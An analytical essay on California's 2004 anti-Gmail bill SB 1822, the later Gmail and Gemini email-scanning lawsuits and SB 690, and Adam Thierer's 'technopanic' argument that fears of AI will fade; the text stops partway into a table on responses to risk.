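# California's 2004 Gmail Bill and Adam Thierer's Argument That Fears of AI Will Fade

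## Gmail's launch, the privacy objections and Senate Bill 1822

Google announced Gmail, a free email service, on 1 April 2004. Advertisements funded it, and software chose them by scanning the text of each message. Within three weeks, Liz Figueroa, a Democratic state senator in California, had amended one of her bills to restrict this practice. The bill, Senate Bill 1822 (SB 1822), passed the state Senate in a much weaker form and then died in a committee of the Assembly, the lower house. Gmail went on to attract hundreds of millions of users.

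Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, uses the alarm over Gmail in his arguments about artificial intelligence. He treats it as a model case of a "technopanic", his term for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, which he thinks usually exaggerates the threat. He argues that fears of AI follow the same pattern. How well the Gmail case supports his argument depends on its details, starting with what Google proposed to do with people's mail.

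### How Gmail chose its advertisements

ScienceBlog's *Google to launch 1G email service* (2004) carries the press release in which Google offered each user 1,000 megabytes of storage, more than 100 times what most free services gave. In the release, Google co-founder Larry Page recalled a user who had to keep deleting mail to stay under a four-megabyte limit. Gmail was meant to make deleting mail unnecessary. Many people thought the announcement was a joke because the offer was so generous and came around April Fool's Day.

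Google's release listed search, storage and speed as the key features and did not mention the advertisements. Google disclosed them on Gmail's web page, where it promised no pop-ups or banners, "only relevant text ads", as quoted in beSpacific's *Google Launches Limited Release of New E-Mail Service*. A Google product director said in MediaPost's *Google Says Gmail's For Real* that users would have to accept the advertisements when they signed up.

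The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group in San Francisco, met Google that first week to ask how the scanning worked. EFF (2004) reported in its newsletter that when a user clicked to open a message, software extracted what Google called "concepts" from the text and matched them against keywords on which advertisers had bid. The matching advertisements were beside the message by the time it appeared on the screen. Someone corresponding about a job application might see advertisements for recruitment sites. Google told EFF that it kept no record of the concepts or of which advertisements it had shown to whom. Advertisers learned nothing unless the user clicked an advertisement, and then they learned only the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

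The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that became Gmail's most persistent critic, drew on Google's patent application in its *Gmail Privacy FAQ*. Besides the body of the message, the FAQ lists the subject line, addresses, attached files, linked web pages and the sender's location as possible inputs. The application also describes profiles of senders and recipients that use their earlier mail. Because a patent application covers what a company might want to do, this is weak evidence of what Gmail did in 2004, but better evidence that Google's engineers had thought about profiles.

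Email providers already scanned people's messages for spam and viruses without drawing similar protest, and Gmail's scanning differed little technically. EPIC conceded that there was no categorical difference between the two kinds of scanning, but it saw a legal difference between filtering out junk and analysing private correspondence in order to sell things. Other critics argued that a spam filter removes unwanted material, while Gmail added material from a third party, and did so again each time the user reopened an old message. EPIC's concession is important because if a machine's reading of a letter is an injury in itself, spam filters inflict it too. The case against Gmail therefore had to rest on what Google did, or might later do, with the results of its scanning, and on whose permission it had.

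### The letter to Google

On 6 April the World Privacy Forum and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, two Californian privacy organisations, published an open letter to Google's founders. It had 28 signatories when Battelle reported it in *Privacy Advocates* (2004), and 31 by 19 April. Accounts usually describe the signatories as 31 groups, but five were individuals. The signatories demanded that Google suspend the scanning of mail for advertisements and set written limits on how long it kept data and how its business units shared them (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Organizations Urge Google to Suspend Gmail*, 2004).

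Google's standard answer was that no human read the mail. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Gmail's Gstring* (2004) quoted this promise from Google's privacy policy, then asked whether Google kept records of the ads shown to each person. The signatories of the open letter argued that Google's answer missed the point because a computer, with more storage and a better memory than a human eavesdropper, could be just as invasive.

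Much of their worry concerned the future. They called advertising a "transient use" and argued that the system for scanning everyone's mail would outlast it, and that other companies and governments could copy or commandeer that system. They cited a case in which the FBI had obtained a court order compelling a car navigation service to turn its system into a listening device. They also argued that people who grew used to having their email scanned for advertising would expect less privacy in email generally. Such predictions are easy to dismiss as panic because they are hard to test in the year they are made.

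### Senders, storage, profiles and the police

People who wrote to Gmail users, unlike the users themselves, had not agreed to Gmail's terms. EPIC put this objection first, and it was the one that shaped Figueroa's first attempt at a law. People who disliked Gmail were usually told they need not use it, but this did not help senders who had never signed up. Brad Templeton, the chairman of EFF, added in a personal essay that senders could not always tell Gmail was involved, because many people forward mail from an older address to a Gmail account.

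Google's terms also allowed copies of messages to remain on its systems after a user had closed the account, which an Associated Press story run by The Washington Times (2004) on 6 April listed among the opponents' main complaints. Years of stored mail would also be valuable for building profiles of users. Google's search engine and Gmail could both recognise the same cookie, a small identifying file in the user's browser, so the company could link a person's emails to their searches. Google said it did not do this, but when asked about the possibility, Page replied that he would "hate to rule anything like that out". EFF suggested moving Gmail to its own web domain so that the two services would use separate cookies, and asked Google to put its promise about searches into the privacy policy.

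The objection about police access was the most technical, and probably the strongest. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), a federal law of 1986, protected email from government searches, but the authorities could obtain a message without a warrant once it had been on a provider's server for 180 days. Google encouraged Gmail users to keep their mail on its servers permanently. Templeton argued in *Privacy Subtleties of GMail* that by agreeing to let Google search their mail and match advertisements to it, users might lead a court to treat Gmail as a database and shopping service, which the ECPA did not cover, rather than an email service. No court had decided the question. If a court accepted that reading, only Google's own contract would protect users' mail from official requests. Gmail's policy, quoted in EDRi's *Privacy International complaint about GMail*, allowed disclosure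 in response to a "governmental request" without defining the term.

Very little of this depended on advertising. EFF noticed early on that the 180-day rule would have applied in the same way to any free webmail service offering a gigabyte of storage.

### The wiretap complaint

On 3 May EPIC and the groups behind the open letter wrote to California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, asking him to investigate Gmail under section 631 of the state's Penal Code. beSpacific's *Advocacy Groups Call for Investigation of Gmail* reproduced part of the letter, in which the groups called the service "an unprecedented invasion into the sanctity of private communications".

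The groups reasoned that federal wiretap law requires only one party to consent to an interception, which the Gmail user had arguably done, while Section 631 requires the consent of all parties. Section 631 covers anyone who, without that consent, reads a message or tries to learn its contents or meaning while it is in transit or being sent or received in California. Google scanned deliberately, the senders had not consented, and extracting concepts from a text looks much like trying to learn its meaning. On the groups' reading, Gmail's users risked criminal and civil penalties along with Google.

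EPIC's wiretapping allegation had two weaknesses. First, it was unclear whether a machine can "read" a message in the statute's sense. Stewart Baker, a lawyer who advised technology companies on surveillance, called the idea "a pretty Luddite notion" in a news story that McCullagh (2004) sent to his mailing list in *EPIC steps up anti-Google campaign with "wiretapping" allegation*. Second, the message may no longer have been "in transit" when it was scanned. By Google's account, the scan for advertisements ran when the recipient opened the message, and EPIC acknowledged that no court had settled what "in transit" meant for email.

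Lockyer replied on 4 June. He wrote that the possible liability of Gmail users and the rights of people who sent them mail were "of particular concern". According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Google's New Email Service, Gmail, Under Fire for Privacy Concerns* (2004), he also said that his office did not have enough information to decide whether Gmail broke any law, and that it would keep watching.

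### Gmail's defenders, and a third position

The simplest defence of Gmail was that it offered a fair exchange that nobody had to accept. Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, said the advertising made possible a service without the flashing banners that cluttered its rivals, and expected Gmail to lead to better spam filtering and search. Thierer, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, attacked EPIC's campaign in an email that went out on 30 April to Politech, the journalist Declan McCullagh's mailing list.

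Templeton's view was mixed. He disclosed that he was a friend of Google's managers and had done consulting work for the company, and he found some of the reaction "silly and a bit paranoid". He said that competing services already had many of the features that critics objected to in Gmail, and that relevant advertisements waste less of people's time than irrelevant ones. Yet he also asked readers to imagine robots that opened their paper mail and inserted brochures related to its contents, and he granted that most people would find this creepy even if no human read the mail. He concluded that people had over-reacted but that there were also "some real issues here to be worried about".

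His organisation, EFF, took a similar position. It declined to join the coalition behind the open letter and opposed Figueroa's bill, arguing that a law aimed at one new service misidentified the problem. EFF blamed what its legal director, Cindy Cohn, called "fractured, inconsistent and often incoherent" American privacy law, and it wanted Congress to update ECPA to account for ordinary people leaving years of correspondence with a third party. It also urged people to encrypt their mail.

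EFF, the best-known digital rights group in the country, opposed the California bill but favoured rules that were broader and in some respects stricter. Later in 2004 it supported a federal bill, the E-Mail Privacy Act, that would have limited providers' access to messages already delivered. eWeek reported that the bill would have allowed access to keep the service running, protect the provider's property and obey court orders. The grounds it listed did not include advertising. EFF's position makes it hard to divide the people of 2004 into those who panicked and those who stayed calm.

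### The bill in April: consent on both sides

Figueroa opposed Gmail without reservation. She wrote to Google urging it to "abandon this misbegotten idea" and warned, in a letter that Search Engine Journal quoted, of "a disaster of enormous proportions" for the company and its customers.

The action history in Open States' *SB 1822* (2004) shows that she introduced the bill, headed "Privacy: online communications", on 20 February 2004, almost six weeks before anyone outside Google's circle had seen Gmail. It became the Gmail bill on 20 April, when she amended it in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Legislators often repurpose an existing bill late in the year's calendar, since a bill already in committee can move faster than a new one.

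The April text, as printed by Search Engine Journal, let a provider review a customer's outgoing messages with the customer's consent, but incoming messages only if they came from another subscriber to the same service who had also consented. Tech Monitor summarised the rule the same way. This was stricter than the usual description of the text, which is that sender and recipient must both agree before a provider may scan a message. An exception let providers keep filtering for spam, viruses and other malicious programs.

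The exception was narrow, and critics quickly found ordinary features that fell outside it. Politech's list, *36 things CA's anti-Gmail bill would break* (2004), begins with automatic replies, such as a politician's office thanking people for writing about a particular subject, and holiday responders that skip mailing lists. Copycense (2004), an online commentary that blamed Google for its bad publicity, added software that turns a typed web address into a clickable link, and possibly the rejection of oversized attachments. Some of the 36 items may have been a stretch, but the basic complaint looks right, because all these features require software to review the content of incoming mail, and the April text made no allowance for them.

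### The bill in May: scanning with conditions

On 3 May, the day of the letter to Lockyer, Figueroa amended the bill again and removed the consent rule, which had lasted thirteen days. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse said it was disappointed that the original intention had gone, but kept working with her on the language. The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved the bill by 5 votes to 1. After one more round of amendments on 25 May, the full Senate passed it on 27 May. The official record lists the vote as 25 to 8, while press reports gave it as 24 to 8.

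The bill the Senate passed explicitly allowed providers to scan messages for advertising but limited what they could do with the information, according to the CNET report *California Senate approves anti Gmail* (2004). The fullest official description is in the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2003-04 Bill Summaries*. A provider could review the content of mail and instant messages only to display an advertisement automatically to the user "while the user is viewing" the message. It could not retain, for any purpose, personally identifiable information or user characteristics gleaned from the review. According to EPIC, providers also could not disclose such information to third parties and had to delete messages promptly on request.

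EPIC also describes the bill as still requiring the express consent of all parties as of mid-2004. That conflicts with nearly all other records, including the timeline from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an EPIC ally. ClickZ's *California Senate Approves Bill Curbing Gmail* also reports that Figueroa won the floor vote after removing the consent provision. The most likely explanation is that EPIC's page combined the April rule with the later conditions.

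An example shows how much the bill had changed. Suppose Ana, who uses another email provider, writes to Ben's Gmail address about a job he is applying for.

Under the April text, Google could use the contents of Ana's message only to check for spam and viruses. Ben's acceptance of Gmail's terms would not change this. Ana's agreement would not change it either, because she does not subscribe to Gmail and the text let only subscribers consent. Google could match advertisements to Ben's reply, which is outgoing mail, if Ben agreed. Because Gmail had only a small number of testers at the time, the text would have barred Google from matching advertisements to almost all incoming mail, and the business model would have failed in California.

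The May text allows Google's software to scan the message when Ben opens it and show an advertisement for a recruitment site beside it. Ana has no say in this and may never find out. But Google may not keep a record that Ben is looking for work or pass that fact to anyone else.

These conditions closely resemble the practices Google had described to EFF in April, so the amended bill would have required very little immediate change from the company. It would have held Google to its assurances later, which roughly addressed the open letter's complaint that the promises were not in writing. The bill did nothing for senders, and a state law could not have changed the federal 180-day rule.

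Google's conduct fits this reading. It had opposed the consent requirement, but its spokesman David Krane said the amendments had moved the company to a neutral position, according to CRN's *Calif. Senate OKs E-Mail Scanning Limits*. Google went further in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, a filing for its initial public offering in which it was legally required to tell investors about risks. It warned that the original proposal could have prevented it from offering Gmail in the affected states, and reported that the modified bill "does not inhibit the operation of the Gmail service".

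After the Senate vote, Figueroa said her legislation "guarantees that our most private communications will remain just that — private". Her statement described what would happen to Ana's email more accurately under the April text than under the version the Senate had just passed. She also told reporters that scanning could let companies build profiles from people's most intimate thoughts, and the bill still offered some protection against that.

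### Death in the Assembly

The Assembly Judiciary Committee received SB 1822 on 7 June. On 23 June it voted 8 to 1 to amend the bill and send it back to the committee, and the bill was amended the next day. Figueroa amended it again on 23 July, bringing the total to six versions. The bill returned to the Senate on 30 November with the notation "without further action".

No reason for the bill's death seems to be on record. The action history gives none, and the California Assembly Judiciary Committee noted only "Dead, AsmJUD", its shorthand for a bill that died in that committee. The same document marks other bills "Failed", which suggests that the committee never voted SB 1822 down, and its one recorded vote had gone heavily in the bill's favour. One guess is that by July nobody badly wanted the bill any more, since the privacy groups had lost the provision they cared about and Google had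 little left to oppose. The record does not show that legislators had decided the fears about Gmail were foolish, or that lobbying killed the bill.

The California Senate returned to the subject on 15 March 2005, when its Judiciary Committee held a hearing on email scanning. EPIC's representative testified about the dangers (Hoofnagle, 2005, *Privacy Risks of E-mail Scanning*). Google was still matching advertisements to its users' mail and continued to do so for years.

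## What became of email scanning after the bill died

At first, people needed an invitation to open a Gmail account. By March 2011 the service had more than 190 million users, according to Thierer's *Lessons from the Gmail Privacy Scare of 2004* (2011), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog. In June 2017 Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, put the number at more than 1.2 billion in *As G Suite gains traction in the enterprise* (2017). The alarm of 2004 had died down long before then, but the dispute over automated scanning continued, and from 2010 much of it took place in court.

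### Scanning before delivery

Keith Dunbar, whose internet provider used Google to run its customers' email, sued Google in federal court in Texas in 2010. Other people sued elsewhere, and by 2013 Judge Lucy Koh of the federal court in San Jose, California, was hearing several of the cases together. The plaintiffs included a Gmail user, university students with accounts run by Google, and people with no Google account. They made the same basic claim that EPIC had made to California's attorney general in 2004, that scanning mail to sell advertising is a form of wiretapping.

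Google told EFF in 2004 that Gmail scanned messages for advertising when a user opened them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2014), Koh summarised the plaintiffs' claim that Google switched in 2010 to a system called Content Onebox. They said this system scanned messages before they reached the mailbox, even when the recipient would not see a personalised advertisement, and that Google stored the results in secret profiles of its users. Google replied that some mail bypassed the system. The court redacted much of the technical detail from the public copy of the order.

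If the plaintiffs were right that Google was scanning mail nobody was viewing and keeping what it learned about users, Gmail after 2010 would have violated the bill that the California Senate passed in May 2004. The bill's conditions would have required almost no changes to Gmail in 2004, but six years later they would have forced Google to run it differently.

The change also weakened a defence available to Google in 2004, that its software scanned mail only after the mail had arrived.

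### The ruling on consent

Google asked Koh to dismiss the case. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2013), rejected Google's two main defences to the federal wiretap claim for the time being. It did not settle whether Google had broken the law, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true.

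Google argued that it scanned mail in the ordinary course of its business, which federal wiretap law exempts. Koh read the exemption as covering only interception that helps provide the email service or is incidental to providing it, and found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that building advertising profiles was neither. Google warned that this narrow reading would endanger spam control and email search. Koh answered that some of these features may qualify because they are instrumental to email, and that a provider can ask for consent to the rest. Critics of Figueroa's April text had raised a similar worry in their list of 36 features it would break, and Koh's test addresses that worry better than the text did.

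Google also argued that everyone involved had consented to the scanning. Koh found that nothing in the terms Gmail users had accepted established consent to scanning to target advertising or build profiles. One clause let Google "pre-screen" content, but the next sentence was about filtering out sexual material. Another stated that advertisements "may be targeted" to stored information, which disclosed that Google could do this but not that it already was. The privacy policy listed "user communications to Google" among the things Google collected, which Koh thought could mislead people into believing that their messages to each other were exempt.

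Google argued that people without Gmail accounts had given implied consent, since all email users understand that software processes their mail. Koh rejected this theory, writing that accepting it "would eviscerate the rule against interception". Legislators had dropped the sender's objection from SB 1822 after thirteen days, but it survived its first serious test in a federal court.

### Why there was no class action

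A class action lets many people pursue their claims in one case, which makes it worthwhile to sue over small individual injuries. In March 2014, Judge Lucy Koh of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let the Gmail plaintiffs sue as a class. She still called Google's disclosures "vague at best, and misleading, at worst". But consent can also be implied if a person actually knew about the scanning, and she concluded that users' knowledge varied too much to decide the question for everyone at once.

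Some users clearly had the chance to learn that Gmail based advertisements on their mail, though others may have seen none of the disclosures. From 2009 to 2012 the sign-up page linked to a help page that plainly stated that advertisements related to the content of messages. A link beside each targeted advertisement also explained that it was based on the user's mail, and 100,000 people clicked that link in a single day.

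Koh also accepted that news coverage could show what people knew. Google had submitted articles from the time of the launch. The Houston Chronicle had reported in 2004 that most Gmail users said the scanning did not bother them, and The Washington Post had found no concern among the current and prospective account holders it contacted. These reports are only anecdotal evidence of what early users thought, but they helped Google in court. The publicity the privacy groups had generated in 2004 thus became part of the company's defence ten years later.

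A Massachusetts Superior Court judge in Boston also refused to certify a class action over Gmail scanning, in the *Marquis Class Certification Opinion*. Neither decision found that users had consented.

### Google gives up scanning for advertisements

Google first cut back its email scanning in schools. Its education service had always turned ads off by default, but while the lawsuit was under way a spokeswoman confirmed that the company "scans and indexes" the mail of all its users, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Google Abandons Scanning of Student Email Accounts* (2014). One university in the case had told its students that software compiled keywords from their mail for advertising on Google's other sites. In April 2014, a few weeks after Koh's ruling on the class, *Protecting students with Google Apps* (Bout, 2014) announced that Google had permanently removed advertising scans from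 the service, which had more than 30 million users. Google promised similar changes for business and government customers.

That left the free consumer service and the people who emailed its users. In September 2015, Daniel Matera and others sued on behalf of people without Gmail accounts, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Ready to Approve Gmail Data-Mining Deal*, and the case again went to Koh. In August 2016, she refused to dismiss it on the merits. Yahoo settled a similar suit before her that year.

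Google and Matera's lawyers reached a first settlement in late 2016. Google would stop processing mail for advertising before the recipient could retrieve it, but would continue to scan it on its servers afterwards, according to EPIC's *Google Settles Wiretapping Suit, Shifts Scanning of Gmail Messages to Servers* (2016). This addressed the legal problem of scanning messages in transit but would have changed very little for senders. The lawyers were to ask for $2.2 million in fees, according to JURIST's *Federal judge rejects Google e-mail scanning settlement* (2017). Koh rejected the deal on 15 March 2017, partly because the public notice did not clearly disclose that Google scanned outsiders' mail to build profiles of Gmail users, according to Fortune (2017).

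On 23 June 2017 Greene announced that Google would stop using or scanning consumer Gmail for "any ads personalization" later that year. She gave as her reason that Google already kept its paying business customers' mail out of advertising, and that the change would bring Gmail into line with its other products. She was franker with Bloomberg, saying that some businesses had confused the free and paid services and raised privacy concerns, and that Google wanted to "make it unambiguous", as quoted in ITPro's *Google stops scanning email in bid to win corporate customers*. She did not mention the lawsuit, but the timing suggests that it may have played some part. Google made the announcement three months after Koh rejected the settlement and about a month before it agreed to a new one.

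The second settlement included an injunction that barred Google for three years from processing mail for advertising before delivery, according to MediaPost's *Google Agrees To Court Order Restricting Email Scans*. Koh gave the settlement final approval on 9 February 2018. The injunction has presumably expired, so the broader commitment of 2017 now depends on Google's own policy.

The open letter of April 2004 had asked Google to suspend scanning mail to target advertisements. Google did so thirteen years later, apparently in large part because business customers disliked the practice. It continued to scan mail for other purposes. In the announcement, Greene praised Gmail's spam filtering and Smart Reply, which suggests answers to messages, and both depend on software scanning the mail.

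### Gemini in Gmail

Google's 2017 commitment covered only advertising, so it did not stop the company from adding Gemini, its large language model, to Gmail. In November 2025 two Google users filed a proposed class action, *Thele v. Google*. They alleged that Google had first made Gemini's "smart features" opt-in, then turned them on for everyone around 10 October 2025 (National Law Review, *SILENT SWITCH?*, 2025). Users could turn Gemini off only by digging through their privacy settings. Unless they did, the plaintiffs claimed, Google could exploit "literally every email and attachment" in their accounts (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). They sued under the same California wiretap law that EPIC had cited in 2004.

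Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury. Wen (2026), an associate at a firm that defends companies in such cases, explains her reasoning. The plaintiffs had listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" gleaned, but had not identified any data it actually accessed or used. Wise also found no real threat of future harm, because the plaintiffs could disable the feature. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) noted that she let them amend the complaint. She did not decide whether anyone had consented to Gemini.

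In 2013, Koh had taken a more generous view of injury, holding that an alleged violation of the wiretap law was enough to sue on. But those plaintiffs had described what specific systems did to their mail.

Wise's point about disabling the feature applies only to Gmail users. If Ana writes from another provider to Ben's Gmail account, Ben can turn Gemini off but Ana cannot, which leaves her in nearly the same position as in 2004.

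### SB 690

California's legislators reconsidered the state's wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. People can sue under it for $5,000 per violation without proving actual damage, and lawyers had begun using it against ordinary websites that share visitors' data with advertising companies. The business alliance sponsoring Senate Bill 690 counted about 600 such suits in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later.

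The bill, by state senator Anna Caballero, originally exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the act's bans on wiretapping, eavesdropping and recording. It passed the Senate 35 to 0 in June 2025 but stalled in the Assembly, where opponents objected that companies could use the exemption to justify almost any intrusion, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection largely agreed in *SB 690* (2026), prepared for the July 2026 hearing. They wrote that the exemption was not limited to websites and could have shielded the interception of confidential communications generally. If so, it would probably have legalised the email scanning challenged by the plaintiffs in Judge Koh's case. The analysts cited Koh's 2013 Gmail ruling in support of applying section 631, the wiretapping provision, to the internet, a question on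 which Lockyer had taken no position in 2004.

Caballero agreed to a much smaller bill, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), concerns only "pen registers", devices or software that record addressing information such as phone numbers or IP addresses without the content of a message. The law firm Fenwick (2026) expected the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. Once it does, only the attorney general will be able to sue private companies over the use of pen registers on websites and apps. Fenwick points out that private plaintiffs can still sue over the interception of content under sections 631 and 632, so the law that EPIC invoked against Gmail remains available against software that reads email. That law may not fit such software well. The committee quoted a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, who had called its language "a total mess"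 and urged the legislature to start again.

### Why the outcry subsided

Gmail's growth to 190 million users in seven years shows that people wanted the service, but it is weaker evidence that they accepted scanning in return for free email. That acceptance is the simplest explanation for the quiet after 2004, and Gmail's growth is the main evidence for it, but many users may not have known their mail was scanned. Google's fullest explanation of how it used mail for advertisements drew 1.6 million views between July 2012 and early 2014. Even if each view came from a different user, that was less than 1 percent of the users Gmail already had in 2011. People who wrote to Gmail users but had no account themselves had not accepted the exchange.

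Another possibility is that the harms people feared never happened. The lawsuits give this some support. The plaintiffs claimed the interception itself as their injury, and Koh let them sue without alleging any further damage, such as a lost job or a leaked secret. Some of the 2004 predictions did come true, though. Critics had worried that Google would combine people's mail with their searches. By the time of the lawsuit, Google was telling users that personalised advertisements could draw on their recent searches or their Gmail inbox, and in 2012 it merged its privacy policies so it could combine data across its products. Whether this harmed anyone depends on whether being profiled is itself a harm. The lawsuits did not test the fear about police access, which was the strongest objection in 2004.

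The objections may also have moved from the press and the legislature to courts and company policy. From 2010 onwards this explanation fits best, because Google faced years of litigation and stopped scanning email for advertising, first for students and then for everyone. It does not account for the years before 2010, when the main lawsuits had not begun. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of public feeling, because a few plaintiffs and the prospect of fees or statutory damages are enough to keep them going.

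None of these explanations accounts for the most important concession of 2004, Figueroa's decision on 3 May to drop the strict consent rule. Google had announced Gmail only about a month earlier, and only a small number of testers had accounts. No one had had time to get used to scanning or to learn whether it did harm. Google's opposition and the rule's poor drafting are more likely reasons.

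## How Thierer turned the Gmail episode into an argument about AI

Thierer first made his argument about Gmail in an angry email, and the episode later became his favourite case study. He then used it as one example among many in a general theory of how people come to accept new technologies. When he and two co-authors applied that theory to AI in 2017, they did not mention Gmail. The episode supports his view of AI only through the theory.

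Thierer worked at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Progress & Freedom Foundation before he joined the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He developed most of the theory at Mercatus.

### From an angry email to a favourite case study

Thierer wrote to the Politech list on 30 April 2004, ten days after Figueroa's strict consent rule was added to SB 1822. He directed his email at EPIC and its allies, whom he called "privacy absolutists", and did not mention the bill. He reprinted the email seven years later in his Technology Liberation Front post on the Gmail scare.

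The email made four points. First, nobody had to sign up for Gmail. Second, it was wrong to equate a company's data collection with state surveillance, because governments can force people to do things and Google cannot. Third, if the critics feared that the government would co-opt Gmail, they should help limit the government's powers and leave the service alone. Fourth, people had a right to trade personal information for free email and storage, and EPIC should not refuse the trade on everyone's behalf.

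The first and last points apply only to account holders, so they do not answer EPIC's first objection, that people who wrote to Gmail users had not agreed to anything. The third point is stronger. In it Thierer, like EFF, blamed weak limits on government access to stored mail.

By 2011 he could afford to be calmer. The occasion for his post was Color, a new phone app that by default shared a user's photos and videos with anyone within 150 feet. Complaints about it were already brewing, and Thierer felt he had been having the same fight for a decade. He described a cycle with five steps:

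1. An innovative technology for sharing information or social networking appears.
2. It encourages people to share more and makes sharing the default, though it usually lets them opt out.
3. It is almost always free.
4. Privacy advocates call for the company to withdraw it or for the government to regulate it, or at least for major design changes. They usually play down the bargain in which users give up some information and put up with advertisements.
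5. Most other people yawn and enjoy the service, and social norms adjust, usually quite quickly.

Thierer called Gmail his "favorite case study of this process in action". It fits the steps well because the cycle describes free consumer services funded by advertising. At this stage his theory covered privacy scares about such services and did not yet extend to technology in general.

As evidence for the fifth step, Thierer cited Gmail's popularity. It had offered far more free storage than its rivals, and people "ate it up". He described the privacy groups' letters to Google and to California's attorney general, but not the bill. He recalled fearing in April 2004 that officials might act against Gmail, and concluded that he had had little to fear. But Figueroa had already acted, and her weakened bill passed the state Senate four weeks after his email.

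Amid the post's insults, Thierer also conceded that privacy advocates had done some good. He wrote that Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and Google had made great strides in giving users control over their privacy, and that "some of the credit must go to the hard-core privacy advocates" who had pushed them. He did not object to people pressing companies to change their policies, only to what he called a "Privacy Precautionary Principle", under which advocates could stop an innovation until they approved of it. By that standard the open letter to Google was legitimate pressure, at least in form, and only the appeals to the attorney general and the legislature were objectionable. His concession also implies that alarm can do some good even when he thinks it exaggerated.

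### Stewart Baker's version

Stewart Baker, the lawyer who had dismissed EPIC's wiretapping theory as "Luddite" in 2004, told the story again in 2012 on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Unlike Thierer, he named Figueroa's bill. He described its two-sided consent rule and reported that the bill died.

Baker made fun of a page on EPIC's website that advised people not to write to Gmail addresses. The page included a form letter asking friends for a different address and recommended four other free services. By 2012 Gmail had 425 million users, and half of EPIC's links led to companies that recycle abandoned domain names.

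His explanation of the pattern is more political than Thierer's. He argued that privacy groups attack technologies early because new privacy laws are much harder to pass once people have seen a technology in action, when they are less afraid of its hypothetical risks and can judge its benefits more easily. He thought that if Figueroa's bill had become law, webmail companies would still have been worrying about liability in 2012 and consumers would have had fewer choices.

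That may be right about the April text. But Baker compared the Gmail that people got with a version of the bill that its sponsor soon abandoned, which makes the bill look like a greater threat to Gmail than it was.

### What makes a technopanic

Most of Thierer's later work builds on a long law review article, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013). The article adapted the sociological idea of a moral panic, in which a society comes to see some group or behaviour as a threat to its values. In a technopanic, the supposed threat is a technology. People usually worry about its effect on children, but sometimes about privacy or security instead. Thierer defines a true panic by an effort first to demonise a technology and then to control it.

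Panics depend on "threat inflation", a term Thierer took from foreign policy studies. The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Showing that a threat was inflated therefore requires first establishing how large it really was.

Thierer's best examples meet that demand. In November 2011 a blogger reported that Russian hackers had disabled a pump at a water utility in Springfield, Illinois, and a congressman called the incident a wake-up call. Federal investigators found that a contractor travelling in Russia had logged in to check the system, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated mechanical or electrical reason. Another example is the 2006 fear that strangers would use MySpace and Facebook to abduct children. Thierer countered it with a 2002 Justice Department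 study, in which 115 of an estimated 150,200 abductions matched the stereotype of a stranger carrying off a child. The study predates both sites, but it is still relevant to the size of the danger.

Thierer gives six reasons why such fears spread:

- Parents distrust what the young enjoy.
- People remember the past as better than it was.
- Bad news attracts attention, so the media and advocates supply it.
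- Advocacy groups raise money from fear, security firms sell products with it, and companies use it against their rivals.
- Academics and intellectuals look down on popular tastes.
- People expect a message to influence others more than it influences themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect.

These forces reinforce one another in what he calls a fear cycle. Activists and researchers raise an alarm, the media repeat it, politicians respond, and their response makes the fear seem justified. He adds that panics do harm even when they pass, because they make people suspicious of one another, lead them to ignore warnings, distract them from worse dangers and encourage governments to control information.

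All six are reasons why people might be afraid whether or not a danger exists. A security firm, for example, can profit from a real threat as well as an imaginary one. The six reasons can therefore help explain a fear that has already been shown to be exaggerated, but they are not evidence that it is exaggerated.

Thierer gives Gmail two paragraphs in the article and, unlike in his treatment of the water pump, does not check the critics' predictions. He reports that a "frenzy of hysterical indignation" gave way to a "collective cyber yawn" as users came to understand that algorithms, not people, were reading their mail, and he says Gmail had 425 million users. For the claim about what users understood, he cites only his own Forbes column. Judge Koh's findings a year later about how much users' knowledge varied make that claim doubtful.

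He also writes that "policymakers never acted upon the fears of the critics", which is true only in that no bill became law. He omits SB 1822, which is odd because it would have supported his argument. Elsewhere in the article, he treats a federal bill to keep social networks out of schools and libraries as proof of how far a panic can go. That bill won 410 votes in the House of Representatives and then died in the Senate, and Figueroa's bill followed much the same path.

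Thierer suggests several possible reasons why panics end but leaves the question for "future study". New technologies may arrive so fast that each fear has less time to grow, or one panic may crowd out another. The media and elites may lose interest, or people may learn to live with the change. Only the last of these explanations implies that people have accepted the technology. If a panic ended only because the media moved on, the silence afterward is weak evidence about whether the fear was justified.

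### Four responses to risk

In the second half of the article, Thierer turns from fear to policy and criticizes the precautionary principle, which he defines as the view that people should not use an innovation until its developers can prove that it will do no harm. He objects that nobody can prove a negative, so a strict version of the principle would block every innovation. He also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people learn to be safe by trial and error, and that a society that forbids errors prevents this learning. Existing dangers then continue because nobody was free to find a remedy.

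Thierer sets out four responses instead of a single rule and orders them from most to least restrictive. He does not sort the Gmail proposals among them, but they fit fairly easily, as the last column shows.

| Response | What it involves | Nearest case in the Gmail dispute |
|---|---|---|
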